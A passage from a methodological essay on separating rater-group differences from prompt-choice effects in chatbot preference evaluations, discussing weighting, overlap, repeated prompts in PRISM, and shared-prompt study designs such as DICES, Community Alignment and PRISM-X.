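If group is the only trait, weighting gives the same answer as standardisation. In the Kitagawa example, 80% of Group 1's prompts are controversial. To match an even mix, each of its controversial comparisons gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each everyday one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A's weighted win rate is then 52.5%, as before.

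Weighting is more useful when the analyst has data on several traits. In the invented case about politics, older people who follow politics wrote political prompts 40% of the time and other older people 10% of the time, which created a false gap between old and young. If the survey had recorded who follows politics, the analyst could give political prompts from older people who don't follow it four times the weight of those from older people who do. The two kinds of older people would then count equally on political prompts, and the false gap would disappear. Weighting can't correct the gap without that data.

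Tomlinson and colleagues are themselves doubtful about data in which people's own behaviour determines what they see. If a website's recommendation system uses only a few recorded facts, an analyst who has the same facts can reasonably assume ignorability. But when people browse for themselves, traits such as age and gender are unlikely to capture why they saw particular options. Writing a prompt is at least as free as browsing. PRISM's survey covers more than basic demographics, but the regressions on topic reported earlier explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest is whim, which would not bias the weighted result, but the part that comes from interests that also affect taste would.

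Large weights also waste data. If group 1 has 84 comparisons and the analyst weights them to match group 2's mix, each everyday comparison counts sixteen times as much as each controversial one. The 84 weighted comparisons then contain about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices, where they could compare predictions with choices from random sets. As they made the sets depend more strongly on preferences, unweighted models predicted better on similar data and worse on random sets. Weighting reduced this loss of accuracy for the simpler models. A regression that included everything relevant about the choosers generalised well without weights. On hotel searches from Expedia, weighting sharply reduced the apparent dislike of high prices. The researchers suggest that Expedia already shows people hotels that suit them,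 so many pick the cheapest. This is plausible, but they had no choices from random sets of hotels to test it.

They also propose combining weighting with regression. This "doubly robust" method keeps the benefits of whichever of the two rests on correct assumptions, but its estimates are noisier. An evaluator, though, would usually base both the weights and the regression on the same survey answers, so one missing trait can make both wrong.

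### Weighting raters leaves their prompts attached

Weighting raters to match a population solves a different problem. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied it to PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition is the selection of citizens by lot, as for a citizens' assembly. They set quotas for seven attributes of American adults, including age, religion and education, and used an algorithm to create a lottery over panels of 145 PRISM participants that meet the quotas. One version of their method trained a chatbot on the ratings of a single panel drawn from this lottery. The other kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of selection.

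Sana and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well the answers followed principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up. With the largest model, the single-panel version beat the version trained on unweighted data in 61.8% of comparisons. The weighted version beat the unweighted version in 52.0%, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%.

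Each person's weight applies to everything they wrote and rated, so weights that double the influence of older people's ratings also double the influence of their questions. The trained model may follow the principles better because it learned from different raters, different prompts, or both. Sana and colleagues wanted a training set that better represents the American public, and for that purpose it may be right to weight people's questions along with their ratings.

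Such weights may have no effect on a comparison between groups. If every older rater has the same weight, doubling it changes neither the older group's win rate nor the as-used difference. Weights that vary within the group, for example to correct its mix of education levels, can change the win rate, but they do so by changing the group's mix of judges and its mix of prompts together.

Something besides representativeness also seems to have affected the results. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone is equivalent to averaging the training objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, yet the single panel did much better than weighting everyone. Its members supplied 5,737 pairs of answers, a tenth of the full set, so training repeated each pair far more often. Repetition is a less likely explanation because the methods ranked in the same order when they shortened the panel's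 training. But they drew only one panel, and those 145 people may have contributed particularly useful prompts. Only 56 of them were in PRISM's United States samples.

### When the groups share too few kinds of prompt

Regression and prompt weighting both depend on overlap. For every group g in the comparison and every topic t in the chosen mix,

P(topic = t | group = g) > 0

If the analysis also controls for other traits, the condition must hold for every combination of group and traits in the data. In practice, a probability just above zero is little better than zero, because the group will give almost no ratings on the topic.

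Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's condition for whole texts is that, given any trait of the rater, every combination of a prompt and two answers must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. No real dataset comes close to meeting this condition, since two people seldom type the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore also give a weaker version that covers only the features of the texts that affect people's preferences, including features of the answers. For example, if only questions about work get formal answers, the data can't show how much people would like a formal answer to a casual question.

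The weaker version is realistic only if the features capture everything about the texts that matters. Finer topics make this easier to believe, but the groups then have fewer topics in common.

When the groups have no overlap in topics, the same data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose group 1 asks only controversial questions and gives chatbot A a 40% win rate, while group 2 asks only everyday questions and gives it 70%. The groups may have identical tastes and A may be bad at controversial questions, or A may be equally good at both kinds of question and group 1 may dislike it. More ratings of the same kind would make both win rates more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Standardisation fails because it has empty cells, and weighting fails because it would have to divide by zero. Regression is riskier because it may still produce an estimate. Some software silently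 drops the group or the topic term, while a Bayesian model divides the difference between group and topic according to its prior assumptions.

Partial overlap in topics can mislead in the same way. If one group asks about recipes and travel and the other about travel and prayer, a regression without three-way terms estimates the difference in taste from travel alone and applies it to recipes and prayer. The evaluator could instead report the difference for travel only, which the data support.

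### An experiment with the amount of overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as overlap disappears. They used a public two-part collection of prompts and answers, in which raters had judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to attempts to draw out harmful content for harmlessness. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so each pair of answers had a verdict for both aims.

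This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to choose how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt. At 0.5, an aim was equally likely to go with either type, as if prompts had been assigned at random. At 1.0, people who cared about helpfulness saw only ordinary requests, and people who cared about harmlessness saw only the others. They built six training sets of 30,000 examples between these extremes and trained three reward models, which predict the answer that a rater will prefer:

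- The base model received the rater's aim as one more input alongside the text.
- The multihead model first built a single description of the text, then passed it to a separate predictor for each aim.
- The adversarial model did the same, but its training also penalised descriptions of the text from which another network could guess the rater's aim.

The table shows how often each one predicted the right answer for new examples. Guessing would give 50%.

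| Match between aim and prompt type | Base, mismatched prompts | Multihead, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, mismatched prompts | Adversarial, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

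Without overlap, all three models fell below 55% on mismatched prompts, and the two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the base model. But on matched prompts, the adversarial model was as accurate as it ever got, so a developer who tested it only on data like the training data would have seen no sign of this failure. Similarly, a regression's success at predicting held-out PRISM votes is no evidence that it has separated people from their prompts.

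The choice of method matters, provided there is some overlap for it to use. When one example in ten was mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched prompts rose from 53.5% to 58.9%, about half of the total gain available. The base model gained only one percentage point from the same examples.

The experiment was easier than a real evaluation in one way, because the reward models were given each rater's aim, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge is usually hidden. The labels for mismatched prompts were synthetic, so the figures for those prompts measure agreement with simulated judgements. Helpfulness and harmlessness also often conflict, whereas age groups or regions are unlikely to differ so sharply in either aims or topics. The exact percentages therefore won't apply to rater groups, but the failure at 1.0 follows from the missing overlap and would occur with human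 labels too.

### Attributes that come bundled together

Overlap can also fail between two attributes of the raters, as it does among PRISM's participants from the Middle East. Kirk and colleagues report that 94% of these participants come from Israel, 57% are Jewish by religion, and 40% described their ethnicity in ways that fall under "Other".

Suppose a model does badly in the ranking for the Middle East. The cause could be something about the region, being Israeli, being Jewish, or how the model handles questions about the Israel–Palestine conflict, which these participants raised unusually often. A regression can include a term for each, but it can separate region from religion only if some participants have one attribute without the other, such as Jewish participants born elsewhere. Separating either from topic also requires that enough of those participants asked about the conflict.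 Too few participants came from other countries in the region for any regression to show whether a result holds for the Middle East outside Israel.

In an ordinary regression, a correlation of r between two predictors multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.9, this factor is about 5.3, so the analyst needs roughly five times as much data for the same precision. The combined effect of the two predictors is much easier to estimate. PRISM's data could show fairly well how Jewish Israelis differ from non-religious Americans without showing how much of the difference is due to religion.

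A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shows that correlation between features of the answers can make a reward model less accurate. They generated preferences from a formula that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions, then varied the correlation between these two qualities in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the model's accuracy on data similar to the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. But on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, because the model had seen few such pairs from which to learn the weights.

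An evaluator can avoid overclaiming by describing the group in the data as mostly Israeli participants and not attributing the difference to either region or religion. Giving every group the same prompts would remove the link between group and topic, but the evaluator still couldn't separate region from religion without recruiting people who share one with this group but not the other.

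## Using prompts that several people happened to ask

People who choose their own prompts sometimes choose the same one. If a religious and a non-religious participant both type "Does God exist?" and receive the same answer, neither the prompt nor the answer can explain a difference between their scores. The analyst can hold the question constant without topic labels, weights or a regression. Kirk and colleagues searched PRISM for such matches, first among the opening prompts and then among the answers.

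### How the search works

The search starts from the embeddings used to find PRISM's topics, which represent each opening prompt as a list of 768 numbers. The cosine distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is zero when the lists point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. The algorithm starts with each prompt in its own neighbourhood and merges two neighbourhoods whenever a prompt in one is closer than a chosen threshold to a prompt in the other. Kirk and colleagues then dropped the prompts that matched no others and the neighbourhoods whose prompts all came from one person. The remaining neighbourhoods are much narrower than PRISM's 22 topics.

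They tried three thresholds. At 0.05, the prompts in a neighbourhood differ in little more than capitals, punctuation and grammar, such as "Does God exist?" and "Do God exist?". At 0.125, the wording varies too, so "Thoughts on the Palestinian-Israeli conflict?" is grouped with "What do you think about Israel vs Palestine?". At 0.2, one neighbourhood contains both "Should the UK rejoin the EU?" and "Do you believe that the UK should have left the European Union?". These share a subject but lean in different directions. A model that tends to agree with its user might answer them quite differently, so 0.2 is too loose for comparing tastes.

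Even with a strict threshold, two prompts in the same neighbourhood can be far apart, because neighbourhoods merge when just one pair of their prompts is close enough. At a threshold of 0.125, if one prompt is 0.1 from a second and the second is 0.1 from a third, all three share a neighbourhood, although the first and third can be as much as 0.38 apart.

Kirk and colleagues took 0.125 from earlier work and used it for their main results. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) used the same value, chosen partly by reading the data, to group messages that made the same claim. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) used a slightly stricter value, 0.1, which had worked best in an earlier test on pairs of messages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of matches that were correct with the share of true matches found, was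 only 0.73 out of 1. Those messages were in several languages and the embedding model was different, so PRISM's error rate may be lower. PRISM also has only a few hundred neighbourhoods, so an analyst can read them all.

### What the search found in PRISM

| Cosine distance | Neighbourhoods | Average size | Largest | Prompts inside (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 154 | 3.66 | 60 | about 560 (7%) |
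| 0.125 | 273 | 3.77 | 62 | about 1,030 (13%) |
| 0.2 | 419 | 4.08 | 98 | about 1,710 (21%) |

The last column differs from the published figures. Kirk and colleagues report that 3.4% of prompts fall in neighbourhoods at the 0.125 threshold, but 3.4% is the number of neighbourhoods (273) divided by the number of prompts (8,011). The average neighbourhood holds 3.77 prompts, so the share of prompts must be nearer 13%. Their percentages for the other two thresholds fit the same explanation. Natural repeats are therefore more common in PRISM than the paper suggests, though most prompts still have no match.

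Repeated prompts help compare groups only if people from different groups wrote them. Kirk and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to one group and rises as people spread more evenly across groups. They compared each neighbourhood's entropy with that of random samples of the same size, then added up the results for gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region. At 0.125, 84% of neighbourhoods were within or above the range expected by chance.

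That result is good for comparing groups, but region is a partial exception. Entropy for region averaged 13% below the random level, a difference of more than four standard errors on the published figures, while the other four attributes did not differ clearly from chance. A neighbourhood about gun laws came only from the United States, and ones about Scottish independence and Brexit came from the United Kingdom. Participants in Australia and New Zealand asked about treaties on indigenous rights. Such neighbourhoods can't be used to compare regions, however many ratings they hold. But many of the largest neighbourhoods, including those on abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, include participants from more than one country.

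The three largest neighbourhoods at the strict threshold are the greetings "Hello" (60 prompts), "Hello, how are you" (34) and "Hi" (21). Together they hold about a fifth of the prompts matched at that threshold. Greetings give people little to disagree about, and voters in Chatbot Arena seemed to choose between answers to them more or less at random.

The next two neighbourhoods are more useful, with 14 prompts each. The "What do you think about abortion" prompts came from people in four regions, about 30% of them Christian and the rest irreligious. In the "Does God exist?" neighbourhood, half of the prompts came from religious participants and half from non-religious ones. These participants were balanced by age and gender, belonged to four ethnic groups and came from every region.

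A better-balanced set of 14 people would be hard to design, but 14 is far too few to compare models. With four answers to each prompt, the neighbourhood holds at most 56 ratings of 21 models, so each model has fewer than three ratings on average, even with both groups combined. These ratings give at most 84 paired comparisons, spread over 210 possible pairs of models. An analyst could instead treat every neighbourhood as a very narrow stratum and combine them all. At 0.05, leaving out the three greetings, that would give about 13 comparisons for each pair of models before any division into groups.

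### When the answers match as well

Two people who typed the same prompt usually saw different models, because PRISM drew four of its 21 models for each conversation. In a large dataset this would matter little, since the random draw would give the groups being compared the same range of answers on average. With only two or three people per prompt, a difference in scores could easily come from a difference in answers. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for "field sites", where both the prompts and the answers are nearly identical.

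They found 124 field sites at 0.05, 443 at 0.125 and 791 at 0.2. In one of the strictest, two participants asked which religion is best. Both received almost the same answer, that religion is a personal matter and no religion is best for everyone. One scored it 67 and the other 90. Across the strictest sites, the highest and lowest scores were 36 points apart on average. At 0.2 the average gap was 47 points, partly because those sites contain more ratings and perhaps also because looser matching lets in answers that really differ.

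Some field sites contain only one participant, so the sites together mix disagreement between people with inconsistency within a person. The cleanest evidence comes from a stricter search for exact matches, in which Kirk and colleagues separated the two.

In 40 cases, two or more people rated the same answer to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 35.4 points. When one model answered "Does God exist?" with just "yes", three participants scored the answer 71, 17 and 17. Participants scored a polite reply to "Hello" 24, 100 and 1. People sometimes agreed: two participants scored a reply to "good morning" 94 and 93.

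In 44 other cases, one person rated duplicates, usually because two models from the same family, such as claude-2 and claude-2.1, had returned identical answers. The scores for these duplicates differed by only 5.8 points on average, and PRISM based its margin for ties on them.

### Individuals disagree about identical text

Imprecise use of the slider might explain a difference of a few points, but not one of 35. People in PRISM gave clearly different scores to identical text, so what they asked cannot explain all of their disagreement. However, the comparison exaggerates the contrast for two reasons.

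First, the 35.4 is a range, and ranges tend to grow with the number of raters. Of the 40 cases, 26 had two raters and the other 14 had three to eight. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every case, the average with two raters throughout would have been about 28 points, which is still almost five times 5.8.

Second, the 5.8 is a poor measure of how stable a person's opinion is. In nearly every case, the duplicate answers were to the same prompt and appeared together, so the participant could see that they were identical and set the sliders to match. A person who scored the same answer again a week later might change their score by much more. The right benchmark for the 35.4 would be such a retest, which PRISM did not include.

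Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for something close to a retest in PRISM. They found 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model, with an average gap of 35 points. One participant rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. A reader might conclude that people disagree with themselves as much as they disagree with others, but Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. An average over cases chosen for their large gaps can't show how large the gap usually is. (That both papers have 44 cases is a coincidence, since Kirk and colleagues' duplicates mostly came from different models.)

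Some of these ratings were also probably made together, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as made on separate occasions. Several of the prompts, such as a thank-you for helpful advice, belong to the middle of a conversation, where PRISM showed two replies from one model together. The paper also reports a broader finding, that a typical participant was inconsistent on more than half of the similar pairs they rated. However, the pairs appear to have been matched by their prompts, so the answers may have deserved different scores.

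Their argument about greetings is more persuasive. They doubt that any real preference could lead someone to score a routine greeting at both ends of the scale, and they classify all 18 of their cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk as ratings with no preference behind them. Many of Kirk and colleagues' 40 cases are also greetings and introductions, and only three concern religion. Some of the 35.4 points may therefore come from people who had no firm view of the answer and put the slider almost anywhere, so the figure is better evidence that people's scores differ than that their values do.

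### Why this doesn't show that groups disagree

Individual scores can vary widely even when there is no difference between groups. If two religious participants score an answer 20 and 80, and two non-religious participants do the same, the scores span 60 points but both groups average 50. Kirk and colleagues' comparison pools all the scores for a given answer and doesn't separate them by religion, age or any other attribute.

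It also could not have done so usefully. A range of 35.4 in cases of this size implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points. Only two of the 40 cases had as many as eight raters. Even if four came from each of two groups, the difference between the groups' averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 34 points. To reduce that margin to 5 points, an evaluator would need around 180 people from each group to rate the same answer.

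Some people also tend to give higher scores on the slider than others, which increases the first figure. This can't affect the 5.8, because each of those cases involves one person with one scoring habit. Kirk and colleagues found that overall scores differed only slightly between groups, so scoring habits probably matter more when comparing individuals, as here, than when comparing groups.

Paired comparisons would remove the problem, but they require two people to have rated the same two answers. When two participants type the same prompt, the chance that their draws of four models have at least two in common is only about 15%. Even then, the two shared models would each have to give both participants identical or nearly identical answers.

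The participants also selected themselves into these cases, as Kirk and colleagues point out. The seven religious prompts about God's existence came from people who chose to put that question to a chatbot. They may have more doubts than other believers, or may enjoy testing a machine's views. Comparisons within a topic have the same weakness. Matching the exact words doesn't remove it and may make it worse, because a narrower question can attract a more unusual set of people.

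### Finding more repeats

A larger dataset would quickly ease the shortage of cases, because the number of pairs of people grows roughly with the square of the number of participants. The study by Petrova and colleagues had about 17 times as many participants as PRISM's conversations, so it would contain nearly 300 times as many matching pairs if its prompts were equally likely to coincide. Researchers could then drop the greetings and still compare age groups on questions that both had asked, although participants would still have chosen those questions themselves.

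Public arenas contain many repeats as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found high rates of duplicate and near-duplicate prompts in Chatbot Arena, both within a month and from one month to the next. But a repeated prompt in a public log doesn't always mean that several people had the same question. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found prompt templates that recurred with small changes, one of them in as many as 81,196 conversations. An analyst using such repeats needs to know who wrote each prompt, as well as their rater group, to avoid counting thousands of copies from one user as thousands of people asking the same question.

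## Designing a study that separates raters from prompts

PRISM has few matching prompts, and the people who wrote them chose to ask those questions. An evaluator planning a new study can avoid both problems by assigning prompts to raters.

### One list for every group

A shared prompt set is a fixed list of prompts for which members of every rater group rate the chatbot's responses. In the simplest version, every rater covers the whole list. Differences in topic then can't explain a gap between the groups, so the evaluator doesn't have to sort the prompts or worry about unrecorded traits that affect what people ask.

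The evaluator should store the prompts along with one answer from each model to each prompt, and show every rater the same answers. A chatbot usually words its answer differently each time, so if the software generates new answers for each rater, two people may judge different texts. A stored answer may be unusually good or bad for its model, but a long list of prompts averages out such accidents better than a short one. Each rater should see the prompts in a random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones, and the answers should appear in random positions on the screen.

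DICES, the collection of safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analysed with multilevel models, includes an early example of this design. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each of the 12 combinations of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. All 123 people rated the same 350 conversations. At a median of two minutes per conversation, the whole set took a typical rater nearly 12 hours.

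Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. By the published counts, this removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, though with numbers this small the difference may be due to chance. A rater who calls all 350 conversations safe may be careless or may really think so, and removing a sincere rater hides part of the difference the study is meant to measure. An evaluator should set the exclusion rules in advance and report how many raters were removed from each group.

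Few evaluators can ask each rater for 12 hours of work. The others can give each rater a random subset of the prompts, assigning prompts separately within each group of raters so that every prompt gets the same number of raters from each group. In the other part of DICES, 173 raters in India and the United States each rated some of 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) also collected many ratings per item, from raters in intersecting demographic groups, for 1,000 prompts to image generators.

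Dividing the prompts among raters can leave very few raters from each group on any one prompt. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 986 prompts remained after cleaning, with an average of 16.7 participants each. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, so a typical prompt would have five or six American raters and, on average, less than one from each of the other 18 countries. Comparing countries therefore requires averaging over many prompts, which is fair only if each country's raters received a similar selection. OpenAI does not say how it divided the prompts among countries.

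Assigning prompts to returning participants needs the same care. In a follow-up on 140 of the prompts, Hitzig and colleagues gave 685 returning participants only conversations they had rated before, and recruited 297 newcomers. This suited their aim of testing a scoring method on new answers. But a difference between returning and new raters could come from the prompts each group received, or from the returning raters' familiarity with them.

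### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, the largest public dataset with a shared prompt set. It contains 233,319 comparisons, collected in two waves in 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Participants chose their favourite of four answers, first for prompts from a fixed list and then for prompts they wrote themselves. The median participant had 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least 10 people rated the same set of answers.

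Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the fixed list of 1,146 prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The figure of 2,582 presumably counts language versions separately, since it exceeds the number of English prompts. The same model generated the answers, apparently in each language, so French and American raters of one prompt may have read answers that differ in more than language. Comparing age groups within one country avoids this problem. Such comparisons should use only the opening exchange, because participants wrote all the later messages themselves.

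Ten raters are too few to compare groups on a single prompt. With five raters from each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups' win rates is about 60 percentage points. Analysts need to average over hundreds of prompts to make useful group comparisons.

Community Alignment can't rank chatbots because all its answers came from one model. Zhang and colleagues wanted answers that expressed different values. Averaged across the models they tested, four answers drawn from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

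When a study compares real chatbots, two groups with different tastes may show almost no difference in their votes on the same prompts if the chatbots don't offer answers on which the groups disagree. For example, religious and secular people might like different replies to someone who is grieving, but if every chatbot gives a secular reply, the two groups may vote alike. Deliberately varied answers reveal such tastes better, but they aren't the answers people would get from the chatbots by default.

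### A fixed-list survey in five countries

The main result on group differences in Zhang and colleagues' paper comes from a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a list of 60, so each prompt received about 1,000 ratings per country. Participants in every country saw the same four answers to a given prompt, apart from translation. One was Llama's default answer, and the researchers chose the other three to express opposing values or a balance between them.

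Most of the sets contrasted either traditional with secular values, or concern for security with concern for self-expression. These two dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. In the chatbot survey, people within each country differed widely, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The World Values Survey covers subjects like God and abortion. If they are right, the same people could have shown large national differences with different prompts.

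The countries did differ in how often participants chose Llama's default answer: 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis leaves these choices out, which makes sense for a study of values, since most default answers leaned the same way. But an evaluator who compares chatbots would want to know about the 26-point gap between Americans and Indians. Topics probably don't explain it, because everyone drew prompts from nearly the same list (the researchers dropped a few that didn't suit some countries). Translation could account for some of the gap, since the answers were originally in English and half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi.

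### Objections to a fixed list

Whoever chooses the prompts influences the result. Zhang and colleagues told Llama to generate prompts that avoided politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights, among other subjects. PRISM's participants raised several of these subjects when they could choose. If two groups disagree mainly about answers on politics, a set of prompts without politics will make them look similar. By contrast, OpenAI selected prompts for which the ideal behaviour may be subjective, and acknowledges that its selection shaped the feedback. The DICES conversations, which people wrote to provoke unsafe replies, are also unlike most ordinary use.

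Raters also have to judge answers to questions they would never ask. One prompt in the five-country survey asks what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Someone without young relatives can judge whether the answer reads well, but has less reason to notice whether its suggestions would please a child. Such raters may give more weight to style and length than the person who needed the answer would. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of their survey that people might judge answers to their own prompts by different criteria.

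For both reasons, a same-prompt difference may be a poor guide to satisfaction in use.

An evaluator can answer much of the first objection by drawing the list from the participants' own prompts. Members of each group write prompts under the same instructions, and the evaluator draws an equal number from each group at random, taking at most one per person so that a few prolific writers don't dominate. The list then has the average of the groups' topic mixes, as in Kitagawa's preference part. Nobody has to define the topics, and the list keeps differences that topic labels miss.

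Some prompts will be unsuitable because they contain personal details, consist only of a greeting or make no sense to anyone else. The evaluator should remove these by rules set in advance, without knowing the author's group, and report how many were removed from each group. If one group includes personal details more often, the remaining prompts will represent that group less well. Authors could also add a sentence about what they needed, which raters would read with the prompt. This would help raters judge a stranger's question, but they still wouldn't have the author's stake in the answer.

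### Crossing the authors' groups with the raters' groups

Drawing the list of prompts from both groups also lets the evaluator measure how much the prompts contribute. Community Alignment, DICES and OpenAI's study don't do this, so the design below is a proposal, and its example results are invented.

In the first stage of the study, members of both groups write prompts, and every model answers them. In the second, each rater judges answers to other people's prompts, half written by members of the rater's own group and half by members of the other. Raters see the prompts in random order and aren't told which group the author belongs to. This gives ratings for every combination of author's group, rater's group and model.

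The table uses the win rates from the earlier Kitagawa decomposition example, in which group 1 asks mostly controversial questions and group 2 asks mostly everyday ones.

| A's win rate over B | Raters from group 1 | Raters from group 2 | Difference in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts by group 1 | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| Prompts by group 2 | 63% | 65% | 2 points |
| Effect of the prompts | 21 points | 15 points | |

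The differences across each row measure "our tastes", because both groups judge the same prompts. They average 5 points. The differences down each column measure "our prompts", because the same raters judge both sets, and these average 18 points. If w₁₂ stands for the win rate on prompts by group 1 among raters from group 2, and so on, then

taste part = ½ × [(w₁₂ − w₁₁) + (w₂₂ − w₂₁)]

prompt part = ½ × [(w₂₁ − w₁₁) + (w₂₂ − w₁₂)]

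The two parts add up to w₂₂ − w₁₁, which is the 23-point gap between the groups when each judges its own group's prompts.

Kitagawa's method gave the same 5 and 18 points, but it required topic labels and the assumption that the people who chose a topic judged like the rest of their group. The evaluator observes all four win rates in the crossed design. In the earlier case where comparing old and young within topics created a false gap, this design would give 55% in all four cells, correctly showing no difference.

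As with standardised gaps, an evaluator should report the difference in taste on each group's prompts along with the average.

None of the four cells includes authors judging answers to their own prompts, so the evaluator should collect those ratings in the first stage. Suppose that authors in group 1 prefer A on 40% of their own prompts, while other members of their group prefer it on 42% of those prompts. In group 2, the figures are 68% and 65%. The as-used difference is then 28 points, of which taste accounts for 5 and prompts for 18. The remaining 5 arise because authors judge answers to their own prompts differently than other members of their group do, which a study with only strangers' prompts would miss. If that remainder is small, ratings of other people's prompts are a reasonable substitute for ratings in use. If it is large, the objection that people judge their own questions differently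 is correct for these groups and models.

### PRISM-X

Another way to improve on PRISM is to leave the prompts free but have every model answer each one. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this with 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, who returned two years after the original study. They compared four versions of Llama:

- an off-the-shelf model;
- a model trained further on the pooled ratings of PRISM's participants;
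- a model that also learned settings for each individual from that person's ratings;
- a model that received a written description of the participant with its instructions.

Each participant had conversations in four domains, in random order. Three were PRISM's conversation types, and the fourth was emotional wellbeing. Participants saw all four models' answers to each opening prompt side by side, under labels that hid which model wrote each one. They preferred the first answer from the individually trained model in 31.8% of trials, from the pooled model in 28.5%, from the off-the-shelf model in 22.0% and from the model with the written description in 17.7%.

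These comparisons between models are fair within each person, because the same person rated every model's answers to the same prompts (apart from some failed answers). In PRISM, models were drawn at random, so the comparison was fair only on average.

This does not make comparisons between groups fair in the same way. As in PRISM's balanced subset, participants still chose their own topics within each kind of conversation, so topic choice could explain a difference between groups.

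Kirk and colleagues found that preferences between the PRISM-X models did not change significantly with the domain. This is some evidence against a large topic-by-model interaction, at least across broad kinds of conversation. However, all four models belonged to the same family and probably shared many strengths and gaps in knowledge. Preferences between chatbots from different companies may vary more by topic.

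The pooled model did nearly as well as the individually trained one, even though it had no information about who was asking. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can be "loosely partitioned by the prompts users ask". A model trained on pooled ratings may therefore learn which answers suit certain kinds of prompts, and so please the people who tend to write them. For instance, if most people who ask how to pray want a devout answer, the model can learn to give one without knowing anyone's religion.

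PRISM-X didn't test this explanation, but a study with shared prompts could. When a religious and a secular rater receive the same prompt, the pooled model can't use its wording to distinguish them, while the individually trained model can still use what it learned about each. If the individually trained model's lead grows on shared prompts, the explanation is probably right.

To save money, an evaluator could use a chatbot to simulate some of the raters, such as those who would judge the other group's prompts. But a simulation that predicts individuals poorly can't be trusted to show how groups differ without a check against real raters. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant using their survey answers. Its rankings closely matched the overall order of the models, but when it read a participant's four conversations, it identified their favourite model in only 40% of trials, where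 guessing would give 25%. When it wrote its own messages, it also raised different topics from the participants.

Real raters are inconsistent too. Participants in PRISM-X scored the four conversations and also ranked them, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time. An evaluator can measure this inconsistency by giving each rater a few prompts twice, spaced well apart.

### How many raters and how many prompts

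The precision of a same-prompt difference depends on both the number of people and the number of prompts, and more of one can't fully make up for too few of the other. If each group has R raters, who each rate m prompts from a list of P, then roughly

variance of the gap = 2r²/R + g²/P + 2e²/(R × m)

Here r is how much individuals in a group vary in their preference for A over B, g is how much the gap between the groups varies from prompt to prompt, and e is the remaining chance variation in a single vote. All three are standard deviations in percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

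The table uses values of 20 points for r, 10 for g and 40 for e. The value of r is the same as in the earlier example of 50 raters and 20 prompts. All three values are invented, and an evaluator should replace them with estimates from a pilot study. In every row, each group supplies 4,000 ratings of the same pair of models.

| Raters per group | Prompts per rater | Prompts on the list | Ratings per prompt from each group | 95% margin on the gap |
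|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 8.3 points |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 6.1 points |
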